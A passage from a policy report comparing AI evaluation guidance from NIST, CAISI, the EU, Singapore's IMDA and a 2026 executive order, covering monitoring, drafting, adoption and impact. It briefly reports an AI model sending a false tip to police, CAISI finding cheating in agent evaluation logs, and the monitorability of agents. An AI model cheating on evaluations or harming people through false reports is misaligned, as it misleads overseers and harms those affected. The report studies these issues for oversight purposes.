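The provider and the office need each other's information to investigate some failures. The provider could see that the model wrote "apply by 1 June", but would not know that the claimant missed the real deadline in May. The office would know about the missed payment but might not know that the provider had updated the model the day before. To detect unannounced updates, the office could send the same 50 questions every night and look for a lasting change in the share of correct answers.

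How much the office retests should depend on what changed. After a model update, it should repeat all the tests it ran before release, including those for data leakage and hidden instructions. If only one housing rule has changed, testing with questions about that rule is probably enough.

The office also needs a limit for wrong answers. Suppose 92% of live answers are correct in the first month. Advisers then check 200 randomly chosen answers each month, and the office starts a new evaluation if fewer than 88% are correct. If accuracy falls to 85%, a monthly check has about an 86% chance of detecting it. If accuracy stays at 92%, there is still about a 2% chance of a false alarm each month, or nearly 20% over a year. That rate seems acceptable when the first response is to check another 200 answers. A limit of 91% would cause false alarms so often that staff might ignore them.

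### Privacy, cost and developers' limited view

Monitoring requires records, which can themselves cause harm. Claimants tell the assistant about their illnesses, debts and sometimes violence at home. Even with names removed, the time and details of a session may be enough to identify someone. Rao and colleagues also cite a study by Mireshghallah and colleagues in which software for finding personal information missed most of the sensitive material in sexually explicit chats.

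Deleting conversations quickly protects claimants but may destroy evidence. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by the co-founder of a security company, gives two examples of how long it can take to discover or report an incident. A false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the police went undetected for 72 days, and OpenAI notified Australia of a breach 84 days after it happened. An organisation that deleted its logs after 30 days would have had no record of either incident left to examine.

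The office could delete ordinary conversations after 30 days and keep those that staff or the scanner have flagged until an investigation ends. It could keep model versions, document numbers and the list of opened files for a year, since these reveal much less about a claimant's life. The office would then lose the text of any failure that nobody noticed within a month. It might accept that for minor errors, but not if the assistant made decisions about payments.

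Staff time also limits what an organisation can monitor. If an adviser takes ten minutes to check an answer, checking 200 answers a month takes about 33 hours. Asking claimants to rate answers takes much less staff time, but workshop participants warned that most people ignore such requests and that those who respond tend to be unhappy. Suppose 10% of claimants are dissatisfied. If 20% of them respond, but only 2% of satisfied claimants do, 53% of the ratings will be negative. The ratings can help staff find problems to investigate, but they are a poor estimate of how many claimants have problems.

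Rao and colleagues cite a prediction by Baker and colleagues that companies may have to run slightly weaker or more expensive models so that agents' behaviour can still be monitored. A company that does this alone may lose customers to one that does not.

A developer often has limited information about how its model is used after deployment. When other companies build products on the model, the developer may not know how people use those products unless the companies share what they find. Privacy promises to business customers may also prevent the developer from passing on what it does know. If anyone can download the model's weights, the developer may not see any of the resulting use, and it cannot withdraw the copies when someone discovers a fault.

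Sharing reports would help organisations learn of rare failures that each would probably miss alone. Suppose ten offices use the same model and each reviews 3,000 sessions. Any one office has only a 26% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 10,000 sessions. There is a 95% chance that at least one office sees it, but the others benefit only if that office tells them.

NIST's workshop presentation *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes this continuing exchange of safety information from formal incident reports to a government body. The ten offices would need the continuing exchange, since a single wrong answer about benefits would probably not qualify for a formal report. But participants in CAISI's workshops said organisations have little incentive to report incidents, and an office that admits to a data leak risks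 complaints and bad publicity. The provider could make sharing easier by collecting reports from all its customers and passing on the faults without naming the office that found them.

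## How the documents are drafted, and where they agree and differ

NIST has so far only described the problems of monitoring, which is usually an early stage in writing guidance. An agency typically gathers evidence, publishes a draft, takes comments and revises it, and may then submit the result to a standards body. The eight cases have reached different stages. Singapore's Starter Kit has been through a consultation and is now at version 1.0, while NIST's draft on uplift is still open for comment.

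### Evidence and comments

Some of the evidence comes from an agency's own tests. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Measurement and Evaluation at the National Institute of Standards* (2021) explains that NIST publishes software, guidance and technical reports as part of the evaluations it runs. CAISI, for example, developed its advice on cheating after searching the logs of its own agent evaluations.

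An agency with little test data can draw on practitioners' experience. NIST began its work on AI incidents with a workshop. It plans to continue with a community of interested organisations and tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an imagined incident, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

Commenters can correct a draft before many people rely on it, but the public cannot always see what they asked for. Comments on NIST's zero drafts become part of the public record, and NIST may release comments on NIST AI 800-1 under the Freedom of Information Act. CAISI apparently did not plan to publish the comments on NIST AI 800-2, so the public depends on commenters who posted their own, such as Princeton's researchers and the NFHA. If a developer asked CAISI to drop its advice on releasing transcripts, and CAISI did so in the next version, the public might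 never learn of the request.

### The two drafts of NIST AI 800-1

NIST AI 800-1 is about preventing deliberate misuse of powerful models, for example to develop weapons or attack computer systems. In an October 2023 executive order, President Biden told the Department of Commerce to write guidelines for developers of such models. CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, published a first draft in July 2024 and a second in January 2025. More than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society commented on the first draft, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*.

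The table compares the 2024 and 2025 drafts of the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. Both set seven objectives for the developer: to identify the risks, plan for them, protect the model from theft, measure the risks, reduce them before release, watch for misuse afterwards and disclose what it has done. A "threat profile" describes who might misuse the model and how.

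| Subject | First draft, July 2024 | Second draft, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Opening description | "Guidelines" | "Voluntary guidelines" |
| Acceptable risk | Set a risk threshold for each threat profile | Match expected capabilities to protective measures, considering the organisation's risk tolerance |
| Release | Only if the risk is within the organisation's tolerance | Decide according to the available safeguards and how well they work |
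| Red teams | Rely on outside experts who are independent of the developer | Choose people able to succeed, with independence as one factor among several |
| Other organisations | Mentioned, but not the focus | Separate advice for eight groups, from cloud companies to the public |
| Appendices | Glossary and example safeguards | Also measurement methods, chemical and biological misuse, and cyber misuse |

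The change on acceptable risk is probably the most important. Under the first draft, a developer might decide before training that it will not release a model that lets novices break into more than 10% of test networks. Under the second, it might decide that a model with this ability needs a filter and checks on customers. If the filter then fails its tests, a developer that set the threshold knows not to release the model. A developer following the second draft should have planned what to do if its measures prove inadequate, but has more left to judge when the filter fails.

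One argument for the change is that a risk threshold requires estimating how likely and how serious the harm would be, and evaluators are not good at estimating either. The second draft warns that test results may not carry over to real situations. A developer can measure a capability more easily than a risk. But it still has to judge whether its safeguards are adequate, which also depends on the risk, so under the second draft it mostly faces the same problem at a later stage.

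Commenters asked for different changes. The AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI development, says NIST adopted many of its recommendations in the second draft. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) praised the new advice for other organisations but asked for five more changes, with risk thresholds first. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) had asked for a way to report misuse after release and for attention to misuse that spreads through networks of AI agents. The second draft partly met the first request by noting that the public can report misuse to the police, incident databases and companies.

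The second comment period closed on 15 March 2025, and NIST seems not to have published a final version. On 24 November 2026, the January 2025 draft was still the latest entry for NIST AI 800-1 in NIST's list of CAISI news. President Trump revoked the 2023 order five days after the second draft came out, which may explain the delay. The draft also cites an act of Congress on AI, so NIST could presumably still finish it.

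The draft remains in use. ExecutiveGov reports that NIST plans to draw on it for a series of security "overlays", which adapt NIST's general catalogue of security controls to AI. A supplier that claims to follow NIST AI 800-1 should say which draft it means, because only one of them recommends risk thresholds.

### Zero drafts and the TEVV outline

Companies, researchers and others have told NIST that they need AI standards quickly, and that more kinds of experts should help write them. These aims conflict, because a larger group usually takes longer to agree. In March 2025, NIST began a pilot project to do some of the work before the formal standards process starts. NIST chooses a topic, publishes an outline, writes a draft and revises it after comments. It then submits this "zero draft" to a standards body, which can change it or decline to take it up.

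NIST offered four topics and chose two, the documentation of models and datasets, and TEVV. NIST's *Outline* (2025) set out the TEVV proposal in July 2025. It is mainly an attempt to give four words consistent meanings, which the payroll example can illustrate:

- **Evaluation** is the broadest term. It means determining how far something meets a set of criteria, by any documented method. The agency evaluates two models when it decides which to license.
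- **Verification** checks a product against its specification. A supplier verifies that its repair tool accepts the file formats listed in the contract.
- **Validation** checks that a product meets the needs of a particular user. The agency validates the tool by finding out whether it helps with payroll code.
- **Testing** is one method of evaluation, which follows a strict and repeatable procedure to measure a defined characteristic. Running the 200 payroll defects is a test.

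A product can pass verification but fail validation. For example, the repair tool may do everything the contract requires, but the contract may not mention the old programming language that the payroll system uses.

The outline also explains why AI systems are hard to test piece by piece. Engineers often test a system's parts separately and then check that they work together, but a language model's behaviour is hard to predict, which makes its effect on the other parts hard to predict too. As with monitoring, developers and their customers each have only some of the relevant knowledge. NIST therefore wants evaluation reports to explain what the evaluators could not measure and why they made their main choices.

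NIST took comments on the outline until 12 September 2025. Dunietz said in 2026 slides, *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, that the team was turning its outlines into full text. The first full text, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), came out in July, with comments due by 16 September. On 30 July, NIST still listed only an outline for TEVV. A week later it published the TEVV-Athlon framework, a separate document that covers some of the same topics and that organisations can use directly.

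### ISO/IEC and CEN-CENELEC

NIST plans to send the TEVV draft to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in ISO/IEC's work on AI. If INCITS/AI proposes the draft and ISO/IEC's AI subcommittee, SC 42, accepts it, experts from other countries will rewrite it as they see fit. NIST expects to have no more influence at that stage than any other contributor.

The outline is structured on two existing standards, ISO/IEC 42001 on managing AI within an organisation and ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119-1 on the general concepts of software testing. NIST wants the new standard to provide a framework for ISO/IEC's current and future standards on testing AI. It would help an organisation choose a type of test but would not set details such as the number of tries allowed per problem.

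CEN-CENELEC's standards for the AI Act can have more legal effect. Once the Commission has cited such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, anyone who follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. Most of this work concerns high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, rather than frontier models. CEN-CENELEC missed the Commission's original deadline of April 2025.

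The AI Act lets providers of general-purpose models rely on the Code of Practice until a European standard is available. Meeting the standard would give them a presumption of compliance, which following the Code does not. The standard would also have to be more precise than the Code, because the presumption is hard to apply if nobody can tell whether a provider has met the standard.

### The eight cases compared

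| Case | Object tested | Intended reader | Degree of prescription | Treatment of uncertainty | Legal force | Provision for revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 | Language models, with automated benchmarks | Evaluators | Medium: nine practices, with many choices left open | Confidence intervals or standard errors | Voluntary | Draft; comments closed March 2026 |
| NIST AI 800-3 | Benchmark scores | Analysts | Low: demonstrates methods | Its main subject | Voluntary | Published report |
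| International Network's guide | Language models, with automated tests | Third-party evaluators | Fairly high: procedures and suggested splits of test items | Keeps tuning and evaluation items apart | Voluntary | More practices expected, on agents |
| NIST SP 2400-801 | People working with and without AI | Researchers | Built around the randomised trial | Depends on the size and design of the trial | Voluntary | Draft; comments until 22 February 2027 |
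| NIST outline and framework; IMDA Starter Kit | Applications and other AI systems | Organisations that build or use them | NIST low; IMDA medium, with tests for five risks | NIST outline: report how uncertain results are. IMDA: minimum numbers of prompts | Voluntary | NIST: outline and draft. IMDA: version 1.0, with software tests added in stages |
| Commission guidelines on compute | Nothing; they classify models by training compute | Model providers | High: formulas and thresholds | Estimates accurate to within 30% | Not binding, but explain binding duties | Commission can amend them; the 10²⁵ figure needs a delegated act |
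| Code of Practice, safety chapter | Models with systemic risk | Providers that sign | High on process, low on what is good enough | Sample sizes, repeated runs and safety margins | Voluntary to sign; the duties behind it are binding | AI Office adds guidance |
| NIST AI 800-4 | AI systems in use | Organisations that run or study them | None: describes problems | Reports a lack of agreed baselines | Voluntary | Published report; related NIST guidance planned |

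The Commission's guidelines are the most precise document in the table, but they explain how to measure training compute, not capability. Compute is easy to define, so the Commission can give a formula and a margin of error. There is no equally clear definition of skill at cyber-attacks or of a helpful answer about benefits, and the documents on these subjects mostly describe procedures.

### Where the documents agree

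The documents on testing broadly agree that evaluators should state the objective before they test, record the settings and methods, and claim no more than the test supports. In its versions of these practices, NIST AI 800-1 asks developers to write threat profiles first, describe each evaluation in enough detail for others to repeat it, and explain how the test tasks relate to the actual risk.

This agreement is less significant than it looks, because some of the documents share authors or sources and the three practices would be good advice for measuring almost anything. The practices are still worth stating, because much published work on benchmarks doesn't follow them.

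The documents rarely specify what result is good enough. IMDA lets each organisation set its own pass mark, the Code lets developers choose their safety margins, and the second draft of NIST AI 800-1 dropped its request for risk thresholds. Two developers can therefore follow the same document, get the same score and reach opposite decisions about release.

### Differences in method and in terms

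The US and EU documents differ on marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds beyond what people can already do. Suppose a novice has a 10% chance of carrying out an attack without AI, 30% with existing models, and 32% with a new model. NIST AI 800-1 counts existing models among the tools attackers already have, so the new model adds two percentage points. Under the Code, the AI Office wants developers to rely on the risk from rival models only in exceptional circumstances. A developer that sells in both markets may therefore need two justifications for the same test result.

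Comparing each model only with its rivals can hide a large total increase, as it can in uplift studies. But a developer that must ignore its rivals may have to withhold a model even when doing so would protect almost nobody.

Other differences between the documents come from terminology. Suppose a model answers 55% of staff questions correctly with the staff's own prompts and 78% after fine-tuning. The International Network's guide matches "capability elicitation" to the evaluation's objective, so 55% could be the right figure for a test of ordinary use. The second draft of NIST AI 800-1 tells evaluators to maximise performance, with fine-tuning as one of the methods, which would give 78%. NIST AI 800-2 calls this kind of work "performance optimisation", which a buyer might take to mean improving the product it will receive. Whichever term a contract uses, it should list the techniques the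 tester may use.

The terms "evaluation" and "benchmark" cause similar confusion. In the TEVV outline, a benchmark is only one way to evaluate a system, but AI researchers often call a single benchmark an "evaluation" or "eval". The AI Act's duty to evaluate a model explicitly includes adversarial testing, so a developer that had only run benchmarks could say it had evaluated its model, in the everyday sense, and still breach the Act.

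"Validation" also has two meanings. In TEVV it means checking that a system suits its user, while the "validation data" that EU providers must document are usually data that developers hold back from training and use to help adjust a model. The outline adds that some uses of "red-teaming" in AI conflict with each other and with the term's meaning in other fields. For example, IMDA counts confusing questions from ordinary users as red-teaming, whereas NIST AI 800-1 uses the term for attempts to get past a model's safeguards.

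### Slow consensus and fast-changing models

NIST published the first full text from its zero drafts project 16 months after announcing the project. If it submits that text in January 2027 and the formal process takes three years, the standard will appear almost five years after the project began, and developers will have replaced their models many times by then.

There are good reasons to accept some delay. Contracts and laws may rely on a standard for years, so a mistake in it can do lasting harm. A wide group of commenters is also more likely to catch what the drafters missed, as the NFHA did when it tested models for racial steering. If each government publishes its own rules quickly, developers may have to run several versions of the same test.

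NIST keeps the TEVV standard general, so it will stay correct for longer but do less to make results comparable.

Dividing the material by how quickly it goes out of date would make more sense. Definitions and lists of what to report change slowly enough for a formal standard. Token budgets, numbers of tries and elicitation techniques change quickly, so they are better suited to dated guidance that an agency can replace within months. Agencies can move fast when they don't need formal consensus, as when NIST and two security agencies issued their practices for incidents during training and evaluation five months after NIST's workshop. The drawback for NIST's plan is that the TEVV draft, which should settle the definitions, is the one that still has no full text.

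### Developers' expertise and independence from them

Agencies need developers' help to write good guidance. The second draft of NIST AI 800-1 says that developers know most about a model's design, training and basic capabilities. Developers also see failures that outsiders never hear about. An agency that wrote guidance without their help might, for example, set a token budget too low for current agents and so make dangerous models look safe.

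Developers also have an interest in the result, because stricter guidance can delay a release. NIST describes CAISI as industry's main contact in the government for testing, but CAISI's agreements with developers are voluntary. A developer that dislikes a draft can refuse to renew its agreement, and CAISI then loses access to models it needs for evidence.

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI has some of the strongest technical staff in Washington, including a former OpenAI researcher, but that no developer or federal agency is legally required to listen to it. Hiring from developers is one way to gain expertise without depending on a company's current cooperation, but it can cause other problems. In April 2026, the White House removed a former Anthropic researcher as head of CAISI after four days, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic.

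The changes to NIST AI 800-1's advice on red teams involve the same trade-off. A developer's own staff know how its safeguards work and may find weaknesses sooner. Few outsiders have the knowledge to test for some risks, such as biological weapons. But staff may hesitate to report a flaw that would delay their employer's product. The EU's Code deals with this better than the second US draft, because it normally requires both internal tests and independent evaluators.

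Agencies could apply a similar division to drafting. Developers are the best source on how long agents run or which settings change a score, but they should have less say over how much risk is acceptable or who counts as independent. Publishing the comments would let readers check whether an agency had kept to this division.

Readers also need to see the test results behind the guidance. According to Transformer, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments in June 2026. The ban does not seem to have covered every model, because NIST's list has entries on Chinese models released in June and August. If CAISI cannot publish what it learns from American models, commenters will be unable to check much of the evidence for its future guidance.

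## How far developers, evaluators and agencies follow the guidance

A company that says it has adopted official guidance on evaluation may mean that it cited a document, used a government's evaluation software, followed the recommended practices, or made better decisions because of them. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that would show it | What could still be wrong |
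|---|---|---|
| We cite the guidance | A reference in a report, policy or contract | Nobody may have read the document |
| We use the software | Logs, or a count of evaluations run with it | The settings may be poor |
| We follow the practices | Published protocols, settings and item-level results | The test may not suit the decision |
| We decide better | Fewer bad purchases or releases than similar organisations that did not follow the guidance | The organisations may differ in other ways |

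Citations are the easiest evidence to count, but they show the least about whether people follow the guidance. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) cites NIST AI 800-2 with the right number and date but the title of NIST AI 800-1, the document on misuse. The error doesn't weaken the study, which is careful, but anyone counting citations by title would credit the wrong document.

### What evaluators publish with their scores

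The same study is much more useful as evidence about practice. Reuel and colleagues first worked out what a report on an evaluation should contain. They reviewed 52 papers published between 2020 and 2025, which made 730 recommendations, and interviewed evaluators, engineers and policy staff. They then collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks and had software check which details came with each score. (The paper is slightly inconsistent about its own numbers. The abstract mentions 10 interviews and 101,843 results, while the main text has 12 and 101,955.)

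| What the study measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Combinations of model, benchmark and metric that lack at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test | 96.5% of 50,461 |
| Combinations with no temperature | 93.9% |
| Combinations with no limit on output tokens | 95.6% |
| Results for agents with no evaluation plan or limits | 100% |
| Documentation available for the median benchmark | 10.7% of a 28-field form |
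| Pairs of model and benchmark that only one party reported | 98.2% of 49,865 |
| Groups of scores from several organisations that differ by more than the study's 5% threshold | 51.9% of 181 |

The figure for agents is the most worrying for comparisons, because a reader who does not know the limits cannot tell whether two agents had similar chances to finish. In the earlier example, a budget of 500,000 tokens allowed an agent either 21 or 65 steps, depending on how the evaluator weighted input tokens.

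Developers disclosed less than third parties did. Across 180 model-benchmark pairs with results from both, developers reported on average none of the basic settings, while third parties reported 16.6% of them.

Some of these gaps may come from how the researchers gathered the data. Results reached the collection through file converters, copies of leaderboards and contributions from volunteers. If a developer gave the temperature in a footnote and nobody copied it, the field would be empty. The documentation figure of three fields out of 28 is especially sensitive to this, because only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching record in the database that supplies most of the descriptive fields. The median benchmark therefore has no record there, but it may be well documented elsewhere.

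The 51.9% figure for disagreement between organisations comes from a small group of results. Among all the pairs that more than one party reported, only 7.2% differed by more than the threshold. The threshold also does not allow for chance variation. If two evaluators both gave model C one try at each of the same 200 payroll defects, with identical settings, their scores would differ by more than five percentage points about one time in ten, assuming the within-item variance used earlier.

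Even allowing generously for missing data, it seems clear that most scores are published without the details the guidance asks for. The study does not show whether guidance has made any difference, because it describes the public record at a single point in time, and NIST had released its draft practices only a few months earlier.

### Six things to look for in a system card

Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google describe many of their own tests in system cards or model cards, the reports they publish with new models. A buyer can check a card for six practices that recur in the documents on testing.

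| Practice | What the card should state | Wording that leaves the question open |
|---|---|---|
| Number of trials | Tries per item, and whether the score is an average or counts any success | "The model solved 72% of problems" |
| Intervals | The margin, and whether it covers only these items or similar ones too | "Scores may vary between runs" |
| Elicitation | Prompts, tools, reasoning effort and token budget | "We used our standard agent set-up" |
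| Contamination | How the developer searched for test items, and the score without those it found | "We took steps to limit contamination" |
| Safeguards | Whether they were on or off in each test | "We tested the model before release" |
| Grader | How many answers people also marked, and how often they agreed | "A language model graded the answers" |

The check should cover each evaluation separately. If a card includes 30 evaluations and gives intervals for only three, a yes for "intervals" would rate it the same as a card that gives them for all 30. Recording what is in the card is also better than guessing what the developer did, because a team may have run five tries without reporting them.

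Meeting every item on the checklist would show good reporting, but the guidance may not be the reason for it. Miller recommended error bars in 2024, and a developer may have read his paper or simply employ good statisticians. NIST's draft came out in January 2026, so a developer that reported error bars in 2025 cannot have been following it. Evidence that guidance changed a developer's practice should include at least a series of cards from before and after its release, and preferably a statement from the developer about why the practice changed.

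### Inspect and surveys of use

Software can spread good habits without anyone reading a document. The main example here is AISI's Inspect, which Reuel and colleagues list with HELM and lm-eval-harness among the frameworks whose output their data source can convert. This suggests that evaluators use Inspect enough to make a converter worth writing, but it doesn't show how many use it or for what share of their tests.

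In the researchers' comparison of tools, Inspect covers recording an evaluation run but not reporting its results. An evaluator can therefore use government software and still publish a score without details of the run. For example, the temperature may be in the log but missing from the table in the press release. An evaluator could also run Inspect with one try per item on a contaminated benchmark. Download counts would be even weaker evidence that evaluators follow the guidance, since automated systems often download the same software many times.

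Surveys could show how many organisations use the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, but the results depend heavily on who replies. Suppose 300 of 1,000 companies use the framework. If 120 of the users and 80 of the other 700 companies answer a survey, 60% of respondents will be users, twice the true share. The word "use" is also ambiguous, since one company may mean that its policy mentions the framework and another that its staff work through it for every new system. It would be better to ask about a recent event, for example: "For the last AI system you bought, did you write down a pass mark before you saw the test results?" Readers can learn little from a survey figure published without its question and response rate.

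### CAISI's agreements with developers

Guidance can also reach developers through direct contact with the agency that writes it. Five developers have agreed to let CAISI test models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had joined by June 2026, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*.

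Under the three newer agreements, CAISI looks for capabilities that create cybersecurity risks, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Officials from other agencies can take part through a task force, and some tests happen in classified settings. NIST said the agreements would also help companies make "voluntary product improvements". If CAISI found that a model could break into a common type of server, for instance, the developer could strengthen the model's safeguards before release.

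The agreements show that CAISI has access to models, but not that CAISI or the developers follow NIST AI 800-2 when they test. When the agreements became public, it was unclear which testing standards CAISI would use. Devin Lynch, a former White House cyber official, argued that CAISI should publish what it is testing for as well as whom it is testing with. NIST later removed its press release about the agreements.

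Now that CAISI has stopped publishing assessments of American models, outsiders cannot check whether its methods match its advice. Developers could help by including CAISI's settings and findings in their system cards, if their agreements allow it.

### Federal purchasing

The government can also ask for good evaluations as a customer. CAISI's partnership with the General Services Administration (GSA) supports USAi, a platform where federal agencies can try out different models. FedScoop reports that CAISI is to provide tools, the planned checklists, and help with hands-on tests in real federal work.

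This route is probably the most promising for changing decisions, because it reaches the people who choose between models. For example, buyers could use a checklist to ask every supplier for the number of tries per item, and suppliers would have a commercial reason to answer.

GSA's draft contract clause is less closely tied to NIST's methods. It would let the government test for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and other factors of its choosing. Some of these are hard to define, and a supplier would want to know what each test measures and how it is scored before agreeing to be judged on them. GSA did not answer FedScoop's questions about its current practice, the rubric it would use or whether it would publish the results.

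The Technology Modernization Fund's *Improving AI evaluations for a smarter future* reports that NIST received a $10 million investment, beginning in July 2024, to build evaluation tools, test models and develop best practices for federal agencies. NIST had committed about $6.2 million of it. The spending shows that NIST is working on evaluation tools, but records from the agencies buying models would be needed to see whether anyone used the tools to choose one.

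### State laws that refer to recognised frameworks

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, enacted in 2025, gives a company a defence if it finds its own violation through internal review and otherwise substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile (NIST AI 600-1) or another recognised framework. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, also enacted in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and describe in it how they incorporate national standards, international standards and industry best practices.

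The Texas law gives a company a reason to keep records that would persuade a court. The California law requires a developer to explain its approach publicly, including how it uses standards, but that requirement does not by itself specify which standards to use.

Neither reference does much to improve the quality of benchmark scores. The documents the Texas law refers to are about managing risk across an organisation, and a company could probably substantially comply with NIST AI 600-1 without ever calculating a confidence interval. Because the law refers to the most recent version of the profile, any revision by NIST will change the defence without a vote in the legislature. This makes it easier to keep the law up to date, but it gives whoever controls NIST's revisions some influence over liability in Texas.

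### The testing framework under Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. It sets up a voluntary process in which developers submit models to the government before release, and it works in three steps, as Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* explains:

1. Agencies measure a model's cyber capabilities with a classified benchmarking process.
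2. If the model reaches a threshold, the government designates it a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to "trusted partners", who get it ahead of everyone else.

The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together, partly to help operators of critical infrastructure protect their systems. The order gives no criteria for choosing them. An earlier draft allowed the government 90 days. The final text rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", as quoted in Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

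The order gave agencies 60 days to write the detailed framework. A White House official said they had met the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials reviewed the framework with companies on 4 August but did not plan to publish it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that it was expected to cover confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was still unpublished.

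#### The lawsuit over the framework

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued four federal bodies on 1 September to make them disclose the framework, its legal authority and the names of participating companies. The government agreed that month to produce key documents but then declined, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In a letter of 30 October, it withheld all 30 records it had found, which ran to 60 pages. No public version of the framework seems to have appeared by early December.

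The government did have to list what it was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the list:

- a seven-page framework dated 31 July 2026;
- a seven-page draft of an executive order from May, which the government cites on the question of legal authority;
- 28 messages to AI developers, 46 pages in total, that identify trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model.

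The third group is the best public evidence that the process is in use. The messages are dated from 25 June to 17 September, so officials were clearing partners about five weeks before they finished the framework. The list does not include the number of developers or models involved, so all 28 messages could concern a single model.

The government says that releasing the records could cause grave damage to national security, and that the partners' names come from confidential customer lists. There is a reasonable case for keeping some of this secret, because published test items would end up in training data and a developer that knew the exact threshold could aim to stay just below it. Attackers might also use a list of partners to learn which companies have early access to a powerful model. These arguments are weaker for the rules on how a company applies and how long testing takes. A court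 could find that the government should release those parts of the seven pages, though Bot Mutiny found no ruling as of early November.

Allen (2026), writing for Protect Democracy, argues in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the executive branch is now choosing which companies can release their products. That goes further than the order's text, which lets developers release models without taking part. But developers may feel less free to decline than the text suggests, after the Department of Defense labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in a dispute earlier in 2026. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute warned that the government could use its role in choosing trusted partners against companies in conflict with the administration (reported in Tom's Hardware, *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*).

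Secrecy also affects competition. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* points out that companies outside the briefing would have to decide whether to opt in without seeing the terms. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) says that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. Nvidia, which supports open models, did attend.

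#### Outside checks on a classified test

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes the most useful technical criticism. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency both sets the threshold and decides whether a model meets it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. Mistakes are quite likely, as the faulty tasks in CVE-Bench showed. If a classified benchmark had similar faults, an ordinary model could appear to be a covered one.

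The Federation wants federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the evaluation standards, because they already have secure facilities and do not depend on money from AI developers. The Federation also wants NIST to publish the criteria for trusted partners. It accepts that an extra assessor takes time but considers the delay manageable. Much of the work could be done before any model arrives, because a flaw in a task affects the test of every model. The proposal seems a good compromise because it would improve the test without making the items public, although it would not let the public judge whether the government applied the test fairly.

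### Measuring whether standards work

Even perfect records of who follows the guidance would not show whether it improves anything. *Towards an Approach for Evaluating the Impact of AI Standards* (Lane, 2024) proposes a way to assess whether formal standards work, and its reasoning applies equally to guidance. Julia Lane, an economist at New York University, wrote the paper as part of a NIST research project, and by November 2024 NIST had approved it for release as a draft, NIST AI 100-7. According to an earlier NIST plan that she quotes, most standards bodies do not track the impact of their standards after completing them.

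Lane treats a standard as an intervention, like a new medicine or a training scheme, that is meant to increase innovation and public trust. Evaluators would define these outcomes, measure them in organisations that adopt the standard, and estimate what would have happened without it. She lists four difficulties with this approach.

- A product may draw on several standards at once, so it is hard to isolate the effect of one.
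- The measure may not match the goal. Bias in hiring software, for example, needs a different measure from bias in farming software.
- Organisations that adopt a standard may differ from those that do not.
- An effect in one industry may not appear in another.

The difference between adopters and others is probably the hardest of these to deal with. Suppose 20 agencies adopt NIST AI 800-2 and 20 do not, and the guidance has no effect. Agencies with a specialist testing team choose the wrong model in 10% of purchases, and agencies without one in 30%. If 16 of the adopters have such a team but only 4 of the others do, the adopters will choose wrongly 14% of the time and the others 26%. In a simple comparison, the guidance would appear to reduce wrong choices by 12 percentage points, though the difference came from the teams.

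Random assignment would solve this, but governments can seldom choose at random who may read a public document. AI standards usually arrive after the technology is on the market, so Lane suggests that evaluators measure outcomes in a group of companies before a standard exists and again afterwards. Evaluators can start collecting data now on subjects where standards are still being prepared, including testing and evaluation.

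A before-and-after comparison needs a group that did not adopt the standard, since other things change in the meantime. If the adopters' rate of wrong choices fell from 20% to 12% while the others' fell from 22% to 17%, the standard might account for three of the eight points. This assumes that both groups would have improved by the same amount without the standard, which is doubtful if the adopters were also hiring more testers.

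The problem is worse for frontier developers because there are so few of them. Suppose three of six developers adopt a practice, and all three then improve more than any of the others. If the practice had no effect, chance would produce that result one time in 20. The six would also read the same papers, hire each other's staff and see each other's system cards, so a developer that never formally adopted the guidance might still change its methods because a rival did.

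Buyers are a better group to study. GSA could give its checklist to a random half of 300 federal purchasing staff, then ask all of them to compare the same pairs of suppliers' reports and choose the better product, which is already known for each pair. With 150 people in each half, the study would have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct choices from 60% to 75%. The exercise would leave out the budgets and existing contracts that affect real purchases. But it would cost far less than a laboratory trial and would provide some evidence on the fourth kind of adoption, for which there is otherwise almost none.

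### Voluntary guidance, disclosure and duties

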